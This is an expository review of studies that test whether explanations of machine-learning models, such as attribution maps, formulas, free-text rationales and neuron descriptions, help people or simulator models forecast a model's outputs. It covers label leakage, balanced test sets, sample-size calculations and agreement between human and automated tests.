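Grad-CAM raised accuracy on the husky task by 21 points, the largest gain in any of the studies discussed here, and removed 54% of the errors that people made without maps. On the leaves, the best maps raised accuracy by about 10 points and removed about 40% of the errors. The Utility scores of 1.34 and 1.13 make the gap between the two shares of errors removed look larger than it is, because a ratio has less room to rise when the baseline is high. Perfect forecasts would have scored 1.62 on the huskies and 1.33 on the leaves.

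None of the maps helped with the foxes. With 30 people per group each answering 21 questions and getting about 60% right, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is at least 5 points, and more if some people are better at the task than others. The experiment therefore rules out a gain close to the one on the huskies, but not a small one. The same margin applies to the control maps. People who saw them did 3 to 4 points worse than the no-map group on two tasks and slightly better on the third. These differences are too small to settle whether a wrong explanation is worse than none, though Colin and colleagues take them as a sign that it is.

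The best map also depends on the task. Saliency was among the weakest methods on the husky task and among the best on the leaf task. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly on both.

Colin and colleagues propose that attribution maps fail on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the classifier uses, but not which features of those parts. If a map highlights the background behind a husky, a person can see that the background is snow and guess the rule. If it highlights the ears of a kit fox and the ears of a red fox, the person still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their size, shape or colour. To test the idea, the researchers compared the highlighted regions of the two classes using a program that approximates human judgements of visual similarity. The maps were less useful when these regions were more alike, and on the foxes the regions were very alike for every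 method. But with only three tasks, any other difference between the fox task and the other two could produce the same pattern.

### Image and text studies since then

By 2024, experiments with attribution maps had produced mixed results. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) lists experiments in which people performed at chance with certain kinds of map, for some of the objects shown, or when the AI's prediction was correct. Maps designed for a specific application worked better than standard ones.

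One response has been to tell people what the classifier detects as well as where. *VisionLogic* finds the few internal features that are enough to reproduce a classifier's output, then blurs parts of the picture to find which parts each feature depends on. A person can work out what a feature stands for by comparing these parts across many pictures. The method's developers tested it on 465 people with the Utility score, in three tasks that used pictures of huskies and wolves, otters and beavers, and the same two species of fox. It scored higher on all three than ACE and CRAFT, two established methods that also explain outputs through visual concepts, and the differences were significant on the first two.

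The explanations look weaker when compared with no explanation. On the foxes, the group without explanations did best. ACE had a Utility of 1.01 on the huskies and 0.96 on the otters, so it is easy to beat. People without explanations already averaged 89% on the otters and 86% on the foxes, which left little room for improvement. In 2022, the average without explanations on the foxes was 60%, so the two fox tests can't have been equally hard, but explanations didn't help on either.

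Some studies of text classifiers have not adopted the controls used in 2020. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) had participants first classify 20 beer reviews and 20 news items themselves, then see an explanation for each item and forecast the model's output for it. The models were 80% to 90% accurate on the chosen items, so participants could have scored about that high by always giving the correct class. The explanations also showed how much each concept contributed to each class, which may have revealed the output.

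### Does a better fidelity score mean better forecasts?

Developers usually choose between attribution methods by computing a score, because testing the methods with people takes longer and costs more. One popular score, the deletion score, measures how quickly a classifier's confidence falls as a program removes pixels from an image, from most to least important according to the attribution map. A fast fall means that the map gave high ranks to pixels the classifier used.

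Colin and colleagues plotted this score against Utility and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. On the huskies and leaves, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. The score also didn't explain the failure on the foxes, where the maps were about as faithful by this measure as elsewhere. The plot has only 18 points, six methods on each of three tasks, and each Utility value is uncertain. The methods also differ in how their maps look, and a coarse, blurry map can be easier to read than a speckled one that is technically more accurate. On one task, the simplest maps were the most useful.

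In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the accuracy of explanations, to separate its effect from that of their appearance. They showed 200 people wavy curves, each 200 time points long, and asked them to predict whether "the AI", an invented classifier, would label each curve A or B. The correct label was A if one 30-point stretch had an added peak and B if it had an added valley. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the explanation, a heat map, to know which stretch counted. The heat map showed where to look without revealing the label, and it stayed visible during the test.

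The researchers divided the participants into four groups and shifted the highlight sideways by a different amount for each. In the "70% correct" group, for example, 70% of the highlighted stretch was the right one and the rest lay beside it. After 20 practice curves with feedback, everyone forecast 20 more without it:

| Share of highlight in the right place | People | Average accuracy | Difference from fully correct (95% interval) |
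|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | −6.6 points (−14.8 to +1.7) |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | −14.6 points (−22.2 to −7.0) |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | −16.5 points (−24.0 to −9.0) |

The accuracy of an explanation affects how well people forecast, at least when nothing else varies. A shift of only 9 time points out of 30 lowered forecast accuracy from 69% to nearly 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

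People's accuracy fell by 6.6 points when the maps went from 100% to 85% correct and by 8.1 points from 85% to 70%, but it did not change meaningfully from 70% to 55%. Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold in this pattern. A steady decline that stops at chance would fit the results equally well, because people with 70% correct maps were already within 5 points of chance.

Even fully correct maps didn't guarantee good forecasts. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many of the others stayed near chance. The maps showed people where to look, but they still had to discover that peaks and valleys mattered. This agrees with Colin and colleagues' account of the foxes. Only 12 of the 23 mentioned peaks or valleys when asked what the AI used, so some people forecast well without being able to state the rule. People's opinions of their own understanding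 were again a poor guide. In the group with the least correct maps, 37% said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct ones.

The experiment has no group without a heat map, so the 69% can't be compared with a true baseline. The poor results at 70% and 55% could mean that the maps were useless or that they drew attention away from the right place. The study helps reconcile the earlier results. Large differences in correctness affect forecasts, but two published methods may differ by much less, and a difference of 15 percentage points was too small to detect reliably even with about 50 people per group.

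The deletion score and the overlap of a highlight both concern the input that the map explains, not held-out inputs. Generalised fidelity applies an explanation to other inputs, which is closer to what forecasters do. It might therefore track human forecasts better, but neither study computed it.

### Forecasting a model and noticing its mistakes

A person who can forecast a model might be expected to catch its errors too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people and a model simple enough to show in full. It estimated the price of New York apartments as

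price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000.

In the first experiment, some people saw this formula and others saw only the model's estimates. The researchers made the same comparison with a second version of the model, which had six more features but gave the same rounded estimates for the apartments on which they compared forecasts. Everyone studied ten apartments. For each new apartment, they then forecast the model's estimate, saw the actual estimate and gave their own.

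People who saw the short formula made the most accurate forecasts, which is unsurprising because the formula was on the screen and they could do the sum. Their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations below that of the other groups (95% interval 0.7 to 1.0), based on a rough conversion of the published test statistic. The experiment with scaled-down prices gave a similar result. More surprisingly, people who saw all eight coefficients had the largest errors, larger even than those of people who saw no formula, because they couldn't use the full formula even though it was perfectly accurate.

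Better forecasts of the model didn't make people better at spotting a mistake it made. The experiments tested this with a made-up apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at 1,516,000 dollars, of which 700,000 comes from the two extra bathrooms. People who could see a formula, short or long, stayed closer to this overestimate than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.3 in the second.

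Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two reasons why people who saw the formula corrected the model less. Having just worked out that the model would predict 1.5 million, they might have anchored on that number when giving their own estimate. The formula might also have distracted them from the odd number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, people valued every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer did any harm. In the fourth, people didn't forecast the model's prediction, which removed that possible anchor, but those with the formula still corrected the model less. The difference was no longer significant when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, so distraction seems to be at least part of the reason.

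On ordinary apartments, people who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although copying the model's estimates would have made them more accurate. The samples were large, and the main results on forecasting and error detection held up when the researchers tested them again. But all four experiments used linear models of apartment prices and recruited members of the public. People with relevant expertise, such as a loan officer who knows what an implausible application looks like, might do better.

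Forecasting what a model will do is a different skill from judging whether it is right. A short formula clearly helps an auditor who wants to know how the bank's model treats large debts, but a clerk who has to catch bad decisions may get more help from a warning that an application is unusual.

### Results by data, explanation and test

The following table puts the studies side by side. All effects are in percentage points of accuracy unless stated otherwise, with 95% intervals in brackets where they are available:

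| Data | Explanation | Test | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | LIME | Forward and counterfactual | +11 (2 to 20) | Hase and Bansal |
| Census records | Four others | Forward and counterfactual | 0 to +5, none clear | Hase and Bansal |
| Film reviews | All five | Forward and counterfactual | −2 to +4, none clear | Hase and Bansal |
| Reviews and records | Prototype | Counterfactual | +10 (1 to 18) | Hase and Bansal |
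| Huskies and wolves | Best map | Forward, map hidden | +21 | Colin and colleagues |
| Leaves | Best map | Forward, map hidden | +10 | Colin and colleagues |
| Foxes | Six maps | Forward, map hidden | −6 to 0, none clear | Colin and colleagues |
| Curves | Correct map instead of 70% correct | Forward, map visible | +15 (7 to 22) | Baer and colleagues |
| Apartments | Short formula | Forward, formula visible | Error lower by about 0.9 standard deviations (0.7 to 1.0) | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues |

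Explanations helped most clearly when the model relied on something simple, such as snow or two numbers, and the explanation made it easy to see. They did nothing or made forecasts worse when the relevant feature was hard to name, as with the foxes, or when there were too many numbers to combine, as with the eight-feature formula. With the leaves, the features were subtle and the gain was moderate. The type of data doesn't decide the outcome by itself, since photographs produced both the largest gain and no gain at all.

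Forward tests may also show gains from explanations, although Hase and Bansal found none on average in theirs. Colin and colleagues' participants also forecast on new inputs without explanations, but they could consult the examples they had studied. This suggests that having to remember the examples was part of the problem in Hase and Bansal's 2020 test. It remains a guess, because none of these studies varied only access to the examples.

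Explanations have the weakest record on text. None of the five methods clearly helped on film reviews, though none produced free-text explanations like those that *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tests on people. A list of the important words in one sentence may be a poor guide to the next, as with "not" in "not bad". But the film-review result comes from only about 20 tests, with margins of error of around 10 points.

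Studies large enough to detect smaller effects are affordable. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. The required group size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting 5 points would take about 150 people per group. Comparing one explanation with none would take two groups and cost about 900 pounds in participant payments, at the 3 pounds per person that they paid.

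## What can make a forecasting score misleading?

A forecasting score can mislead when people can pass the test without understanding the model. If an explanation begins "The model refused this application because", volunteers will forecast the refusal correctly even if they have no idea how the model treats debt. A larger sample makes the score more exact but doesn't fix this problem.

### Explanations that give away the output

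Label leakage occurs when an explanation reveals the output to be forecast without conveying how the black-box model f reached it. The simplest protection is to test people on inputs other than the explained one. This is often impractical with free-text explanations, because a sentence explaining the answer to one quiz question may be irrelevant to any other question. In those cases, researchers have to test people on the explained input and correct for leakage afterwards.

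Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed such a correction, known as LAS. Their simulator, a language model called T5, makes three forecasts for each case: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. The score then takes four steps:

1. Count a case as leaking if the forecast from the explanation alone is right, and as non-leaking if it is wrong.
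2. Compute each case's gain. It is 1 if the explanation turned a wrong forecast from the input into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise.
3. Average the gains separately over the leaking and the non-leaking cases.
4. Take the plain average of those two numbers, however many cases each group contains.

One quiz question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and offers passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation was that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted. T5 could forecast the answer from that sentence without seeing the question, so the case counts as leaking. T5's forecast from the question alone had been wrong, so the gain is 1.

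Suppose two explanation methods, P and Q, each explain 100 outputs:

| | Cases | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, leaking | 90 | 63 | 90 | +30 points |
| P, non-leaking | 10 | 7 | 5 | −20 points |
| Q, leaking | 50 | 35 | 45 | +20 points |
| Q, non-leaking | 50 | 35 | 40 | +10 points |

The simulator gets 95% right with P's explanations and 85% with Q's. Both start from 70%, so P has the larger unadjusted gain (25 points against 15). But P's LAS is (30 − 20)/2 = 5, while Q's is (20 + 10)/2 = 15. The simulator is more accurate with P's explanations because they leak more often. When they don't leak, they lower its accuracy by 20 points.

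Something similar happened on the real quiz questions. Hase and colleagues compared explanations written by people with those of four language-model systems:

| Source of the explanations | Simulator's accuracy | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| One network that answers, then explains its answer | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| People | 90.1% | +14.7 |
| A system that writes an explanation for every option, then chooses | 88.5% | +10.3 |
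| A system that writes one explanation, then chooses | 82.2% | +3.8 |
| One network that explains without seeing its answer | 81.1% | −7.1 |

The system with the highest accuracy falls to fourth place. Its exact rank is uncertain because its score has a margin of error of 4 points. Two further training runs gave it +0.3 and +6.3, and the +6.3 would have put it third. But in all three runs, people came first and the system that explains every option came second.

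LAS is unstable when nearly all explanations leak. In the invented example, one more correct forecast among P's ten non-leaking cases would double its LAS from 5 to 10. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined because there is no non-leaking group to include in the average.

Detecting leakage is also error-prone. With three options, a simulator that gets no information from an explanation will still guess right a third of the time, and each correct guess counts as a leak. Missed leaks were more common than false ones when three of the researchers took the simulator's place on 600 cases. They could forecast the output from the explanation alone in 87 of the 214 cases that T5 had classed as non-leaking.

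### Does the adjustment throw away good information?

Good reasons usually make the conclusion easy to infer. If a loan officer says "her debts are three times her income", anyone can infer that the loan was refused, and it would be odd to mark the officer down for that. A system trained to avoid any such leakage might give explanations too vague to be useful.

Hase and colleagues agree that leakage does not make an explanation bad. They estimate that people's own explanations leak about 85% of the time on the quiz questions and 97% on a second dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They reply that LAS keeps the leaking cases, which supply half of the score. It only prevents a method from scoring higher by leaking more often than other methods.

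This answers the objection that LAS penalises good reasons, but a problem remains in the leaking group. The simulator is nearly always right there once it has the explanation, so the gain mostly reflects how often it was wrong without the explanation. Simply stating "The model refuses" would produce as large a gain as the officer's remark about debts and income.

Changing the input separates explanations that give reasons from those that only restate the output. The officer's remark helps a forecaster predict what the model would do if the applicant paid off most of her debts, but "the model refuses" does not. In counterfactual simulation, the forecaster already knows the original output, so restating it adds nothing to the baseline. Where researchers can run such a test, it is preferable to adjusting for leakage afterwards because it removes the benefit of leakage without discarding the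 reasons.

Asking people to rate the explanations does not avoid the problem. In 902 ratings by crowdworkers, the strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

### Forecasters who know the right answer

Someone who knows the subject can predict an accurate model's outputs by giving the true answers. If the model labels film reviews as positive or negative with 95% accuracy, she predicts 95% of its outputs correctly. If she judges only 90% of reviews correctly, and her mistakes are independent of the model's, she still predicts 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of them.

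Now suppose explanations show her that the model takes sarcastic praise literally, which accounts for 30 of its 50 mistakes in 1,000 reviews. Learning this raises her score only from 95% to 98%. If the tester balances the reviews so that the model got half of them wrong, it raises her score from 50% to 80%.

A balanced score doesn't estimate how well the forecaster would do in everyday use, where errors are rare. To estimate that, the tester can weight her score on each half of the test by how often those cases really occur: 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 60% = 98%.

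Hase and Bansal balanced their inputs to include equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. This also means that someone who forecasts "positive" every time does no better than chance. They used a screening test to check that participants understood the balancing, because a sensible person who hasn't heard of it will assume that the model is usually right.

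A score can still be misleading on a balanced dataset, where the model is right on half the inputs, if the forecaster makes the same mistakes as the model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language-model simulators a description of a classification task and the class names, but no explanations or examples of the model's behaviour. On several balanced datasets, the simulators still matched more than 70% of the model's outputs. Always giving the true answer would have matched only 50%, so the simulators must have reproduced at least 40% of the model's errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Perhaps this is because both misclassify the same ambiguous texts.

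A tester therefore needs the no-explanation baseline as well as balancing. The explanations that Poché and colleagues tested improved only slightly on that baseline with three of the four simulators, and the fourth showed the reverse pattern. One case suggests that an explanation's content may matter little when the forecaster knows the subject. The task was to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons by their biographies. One method described the class "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs that somebody is not a dentist. The simulator's average score was 0.712 with either explanation.

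The gains were clearest in distinguishing similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators' own knowledge helped least. The simulators were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and larger models may use explanations better.

Another remedy is to hide the class names. A forecaster choosing between "Class_0" and "Class_1" can't rely only on what she knows about surgeons, because she must first work out which label means "surgeon". But this allows leakage again. Poché and colleagues built a deliberately empty explanation that only attaches the word "surgeon" to Class_0, and it beat every real concept-based method they tested. Replacing the word with a code wouldn't help much, since any description of a surgeon's work also reveals what the label means. They recommend including an empty explanation like this whenever the class names are hidden. A method that can't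 beat it may be helping forecasters only by revealing what the labels mean.

### Test inputs that are too close or too far

A forecasting score can be misleadingly high when the test inputs are nearly identical to the explained input, because the model's output will rarely change. For example, an explanation of why a model refused an applicant with an income of 30,000 might be tested on incomes of 30,010 and 30,020. If the model gives the same output on 98% of these inputs, a person can score 98% without the explanation by always predicting refusal, so the explanation can add at most 2 percentage points.

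To prevent forecasters from scoring well by repeating the original output, Hase and Bansal chose edits so that each had a 50% chance of leaving the output unchanged. Repeating the original output then scores about 50%. Some of the test inputs were odd, because their program swapped words at random until it found edits of the required kind. One edited film review contains the phrase "vibrant with devoid events". Hase and Bansal argue that a full account of the model's behaviour includes what it does with such inputs. An auditor who cares about real reviews may reasonably give them less weight.

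Inputs that are too far away cause the opposite error. Suppose an explanation is relevant to 40 of 100 test inputs and raises accuracy on those from 60% to 85%. The average gain over all 100 is 10 points. If the explanation were relevant to only 10 of the 100, the same improvement on those 10 would give an average gain of 2.5 points, which most studies would report as no effect.

Test inputs that are far from the original can also make a score misleading, because forecasting the answer may require knowledge that the explanation doesn't cover. Mayne and colleagues take an example from earlier work in which a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. The test question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation may be entirely accurate, but forecasting the answer requires knowing how much the model thinks a dollar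 bill weighs.

Mayne and colleagues use real records instead of edited ones, which ensures that the inputs are plausible. For each patient, employee or bank customer in a dataset, they look for others who differ in at most two features, and they make sure that the true answers among these neighbours are mixed. Allowing two differences tests whether an explanation covers features that act together. They report that their conclusions hold under other limits on the number of differing features. The method is harder to apply to free text, which has no fixed list of features to count.

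Even with real neighbours, the result depends on the share of inputs on which the output stays the same. Without explanations, the five language models used as forecasters in that study wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same, depending on the forecaster. Explanations cut this to between 12% and 20%. Suppose an explanation only lowers this error rate, from 35% to 18%. If the output is unchanged on 80% of the test inputs, accuracy rises by 0.8 × 17 = 13.6 points, but if it is unchanged on half of them, accuracy rises by 8.5 points. To guard against misreading such gains, testers can publish the score of a forecaster who always repeats the original answer and report the gains on changed and unchanged outputs separately.

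Differences in test inputs may also explain why studies disagree. Mayne and colleagues found that language models' explanations of their own answers improve forecasts. *Would this change your answer?* found no improvement for models without special training, and suggests that the studies' different tasks may be the reason. How researchers generate follow-up questions also matters.

### How many answers are enough?

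Suppose people forecast 70% of a model's outputs correctly without explanations, and a tester wants to know whether explanations raise this to 75%. She plans two separate groups and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. If all answers are independent, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 answers.

Answers from the same person won't be independent. Someone who has worked out how the model treats debt will get most of her questions right, and someone who has misread the instructions will get many wrong. In the extreme case, where each person gets either everything right or everything wrong, twenty answers from one person provide no more information than one.

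Statisticians measure this with the correlation ρ between two answers from the same person. If each person gives m answers, the tester must multiply the number of answers by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 answers each:

| ρ | Design effect | Answers per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1,250 | 63 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | about 2,400 | about 120 |
| 0.10 | 2.90 | about 3,600 | about 180 |

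Baer and colleagues' calculation, also for 20 questions per person, implies 150 people per group, which falls between the last two rows.

Asking each person more questions is a poor substitute for recruiting more people. If ten people gave 125 answers each, the tester would have 1,250 answers, but with a correlation of ρ = 0.05 between answers from the same person, they would be worth only about 170 independent ones. At that correlation, one person's answers are never worth more than 20 independent ones, however many questions they answer.

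Testing the same people with and without explanations can reduce the sample size needed, because differences in ability largely cancel out. The sample size then depends on how many answers change. If explanations correct 10% of all answers and make 5% wrong, the tester needs about 460 pairs of answers, before allowing for any remaining correlation. If they correct 20% and make 15% wrong, the gain is still 5 points, but she needs about 1,100 pairs. This design brings back the problem of practice, but an extra group that answers twice without explanations would measure the effect.

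Answers about the same test input are also related. If an input is unusually confusing, everyone who sees it is likely to get it wrong, and recruiting more people won't average that out. Hase and Bansal gave all participants in a data domain the same inputs, so they computed their margins of error by repeatedly resampling both people and inputs, with replacement, and recalculating the gain each time. With 179 to 320 responses per condition, the margins were 8 to 13 points. Detecting a 5-point gain with 80% probability requires a margin of about 3.5 points. If 200 responses give a margin of 10 points, reaching 3.5 takes roughly eight times as many responses, or 1,600 for each explanation method, and the extra responses would have to include new inputs as well as new people.

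Programs can easily produce thousands of forecasts, but these come in clusters too. Forecasts from one simulator share its tendencies, such as how often it predicts a change, so Mayne and colleagues compute clustered intervals across their five forecasters. Small batches also add noise. A single run in the protocol that Poché and colleagues replicated yields 20 forecasts, so one answer moves the score by 5 percentage points, as much as the gain the tester is looking for. They pooled five runs for each score, giving 100 forecasts, and repeated this ten times to see how much the scores varied.

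## Can a program stand in for the human forecaster?

Testing explanations on people is slow. To check the automatic benchmark in *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) had ten people spend 40 hours each forecasting a language model's answers. Together they covered 1,848 prompts, at about 13 minutes per prompt. At that pace, covering the full benchmark's 18,000 test questions under all five conditions would take about 19,500 hours.

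A simulator can predict the model's output on every test input, and can do so again whenever a developer changes the explanation method. But its score measures how much an explanation helps the simulator, which may be more or less than it helps people.

### Networks that learn from explanations

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat the black-box model f as a teacher and train other networks, the students, to imitate it. They compare this to someone studying past university applications to predict an admissions committee's next decision. If the committee's comments on past cases are informative, they should improve the prediction. The test has four steps:

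1. Run f on a set of inputs and record its outputs. The true answers play no part.
2. Train one student on these inputs and outputs.
3. Train another student on the same inputs and outputs, plus an explanation of each output.
4. Give both students new inputs without explanations and count how often each one matches f.

The difference between the two students' accuracies is the value of the explanations.

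Withholding explanations in step 4 prevents label leakage. Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated this with explanations that encode f's output by highlighting the first 10% of a review's words if the output is "positive" and the next 10% if it is "negative". A simulator that saw the highlights at test time could learn the code and score 100%, but a student that sees only the review can't use it. With leakage-adjusted simulatability, the simulator instead sees the explanation, and the metric corrects for leakage afterwards.

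In the main experiment, f was a BERT network that labelled film reviews with 93.5% accuracy. Each explanation highlighted the 10% of words that an attribution method ranked highest. Some students learned to give these words more attention, meaning more weight when the network combines information from different words. Others learned to predict the highlighted words as a second task. The table shows how often three of the students matched f:

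| Words highlighted in training | BERT, attention, 1,000 reviews | LSTM with attention, attention, 1,000 reviews | Plain LSTM, second task, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 78.2% | 71.1% |
| The code | 82.8% | 68.0% | 77.4% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 78.2% | 75.8% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| f's own attention weights | 93.9% | 81.1% | 78.1% |

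(An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text word by word.)

Attention weights and Integrated Gradients helped all three students. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that the code doesn't beat training without explanations. That is clearly right for the first two students, but the plain LSTM gained 6 points from the code and 5 from random words, although the paper doesn't mark either gain as statistically significant. Perhaps the second task helps this network learn no matter which words are highlighted. If so, random words are the fairer baseline, and the gain from attention weights shrinks from 7.0 points to 2.3.

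The students may also have learned more about film reviews than about f, because highlighting words such as "dreadfully boring" could help them label reviews correctly. In the tests with people, the researchers balanced the reviews f labelled correctly with those it got wrong, but they don't report doing so for the students.

The gain also depends on how many examples the student is trained on. On a question-answering task, explanations raised a student's score by 7.9 points with 250 examples and by 2.9 with 4,000, but the gain disappeared with 16,000. With enough examples, a student can learn f's behaviour without explanations. Testers therefore have to limit the student, and *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) mentions using a simpler network than f or training the student on only part of f's training data.

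The ranking of explanation methods depends on which student is used. Pruthi and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. When they varied only settings such as the learning rate, the average τ was 0.95. Across different students and ways of learning, it was 0.52, which means that two rankings put about 76% of the pairs of methods in the same order on average. DeepLIFT, another attribution method, came second with a large BERT student but tied for last with a smaller one, although both students learned its explanations as a second task.

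### Language models that read explanations

A language model can read an explanation and forecast f's output without special training. In ALMANACS, f is also a language model, and it answers yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. Mills and colleagues chose questions without objectively right answers so that the simulator, GPT-4, couldn't forecast well just by knowing the subject.

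The questions come from templates with five gaps, each of which can take 15 phrases. Some phrases occur only in the test questions. For each test question, GPT-4 received the ten most similar training questions, f's probability of answering "yes" to each, and an explanation of each answer. It then forecast f's probability of answering "yes" to the test question, without receiving the explanation for that question.

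The main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If f's probability of "yes" is y and the forecast is p, the divergence is

y ln(y/p) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − p)).

An exact forecast scores 0. If f's probability is 0.8 and the forecast is 0.6, the score is 0.09, which is typical of the averages below:

| Forecast | Flan-Alpaca, 3 billion parameters | Vicuna, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
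| f's average answer every time | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 without explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with a similar question that f answered differently | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with f's own stated reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 with the words that got most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No kind of explanation reliably improved the forecasts. The largest change on any topic made them worse. Adding Vicuna's own reasons raised GPT-4's divergence on questions about situational awareness from 0.12 to 0.27.

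Mills and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all by replacing f with an invented model that followed a simple formula. Without explanations, GPT-4's divergence was 0.54. A vague description of the formula cut it to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. GPT-4 can use an informative explanation, at least when the model is simple and GPT-4's forecasts start out poor. Its forecasts for the real models were already much better, so explanations had less room to improve them.

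Later tests have been more favourable. In February 2026, Mayne and colleagues reported that explanations from every model they tested improved forecasts, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. They used different questions from ALMANACS, and their test inputs differed from the explained input in at most two features, whereas ALMANACS uses phrases that the simulator hasn't seen. ALMANACS also tested only two small models from 2023. Its result holds for those models and questions, but it is poor evidence about current models.

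In June 2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared several kinds of explanation on one task. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages. Given one answer and its explanation, GPT-5-mini forecast the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the average gain in exactly correct forecasts:

| Explanation | Gain in points |
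|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 21.5 |
| The most influential sentence of the passage | 13.8 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.6 |
| Reasons the model gave after answering | 3.5 |
| The influential evidence, rewritten by a language model | 2.1 |
| The most influential words alone | −0.3 |

Most of the gain from step-by-step reasoning carried over to forecasts of other models. Llama 3's reasoning improved forecasts of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. The reasoning probably helped GPT-5-mini work out what the passage did and didn't contain, which any competent model would take into account. A tester who wants to know what an explanation reveals about one particular model could subtract the average gain for the other models, which would leave about 6 points here.

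The paper also reports results from student networks trained on the same explanations. These results agreed most closely with GPT-5-mini's for step-by-step reasoning, but for several attribution-based explanations the students' gains were weakly or negatively correlated with GPT-5-mini's. These correlations are very uncertain because they use only three models and two closely related scores.

### Predicting the activity of a single unit

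Some explanations describe one unit inside a network instead of the network's output. A unit produces a number, called its activation, for each word or word fragment the network reads. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) gives explanations for every such unit in GPT-2 XL, far more than people could check.

"Language models can explain neurons in language models" used GPT-4 to write a short description of what activates a unit, based on text marked with the unit's activations. A simulator then used only that description to predict the unit's activation at each word of other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose a unit's activations on five words are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. Given the description "legal terms", the simulator might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97,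 even though the simulator missed the weak activation on the last word.

Later versions need less computation because the simulator predicts only whether a text activates the unit. Strong activations are rare, so testers add texts they know will produce them. A description that fits those texts may still be wrong about weaker activations.

Prior knowledge is less of a problem here than with film reviews, because a simulator has little basis for guessing what an arbitrary unit does. But a correct description of one unit may reveal almost nothing about the network's output, which depends on many units together.

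### Do simulators agree with people?

Pruthi and colleagues also tested their explanations on 30 crowdworkers. Each worker saw 40 reviews with the model's outputs and some words already highlighted, then predicted the model's outputs on 20 new reviews. Workers who had seen random words highlighted got 75% right, compared with 69% for attention weights and 68% for LIME. The student networks, however, had ranked attention weights first and random words near the bottom.

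With ten workers per group, though, the margin of error on each difference is at least 9 points, so the workers' results neither confirm nor contradict the students'. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) calls the difference between the human and automated results significant, which is too strong for a study of this size. The paper does identify a weakness of the student test, which isn't designed to reproduce what people see. The students learned from at least 1,000 reviews and the workers from 40. The paper's simulated agents instead receive the information a person in the study would get.

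Over five topics combined, no explanation clearly helped either Mills and colleagues' ten human forecasters or GPT-4 predict the model's behaviour. This agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for people, because two unrelated tests would also agree if neither could detect an effect. On hiring decisions, the model's stated reasons and highlighted words helped people, while GPT-4 forecast equally well without them.

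Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023), in *MaNtLE*, ran both kinds of test on explanations written as short sentences. Their program reads about ten of a classifier's outputs and writes a rule such as "If fruit color is red, then apple". For the simulated test, a parser turned each sentence into a condition that a computer could apply. The researchers used three datasets and four classifiers for each, and allowed each explanation method at most 15 runs of the classifier. They then had 23 people forecast a classifier's outputs on the Adult census data before and after seeing explanations:

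| Method | Simulated: right on the examples explained | Simulated: right on new examples | People: forecasts that improved | People: forecasts that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaNtLE | 72% | 55% | 46% | 19% |
| Anchors | 65% | 60% | 19% | 31% |
| LIME | 53% | 51% | 15% | 38% |

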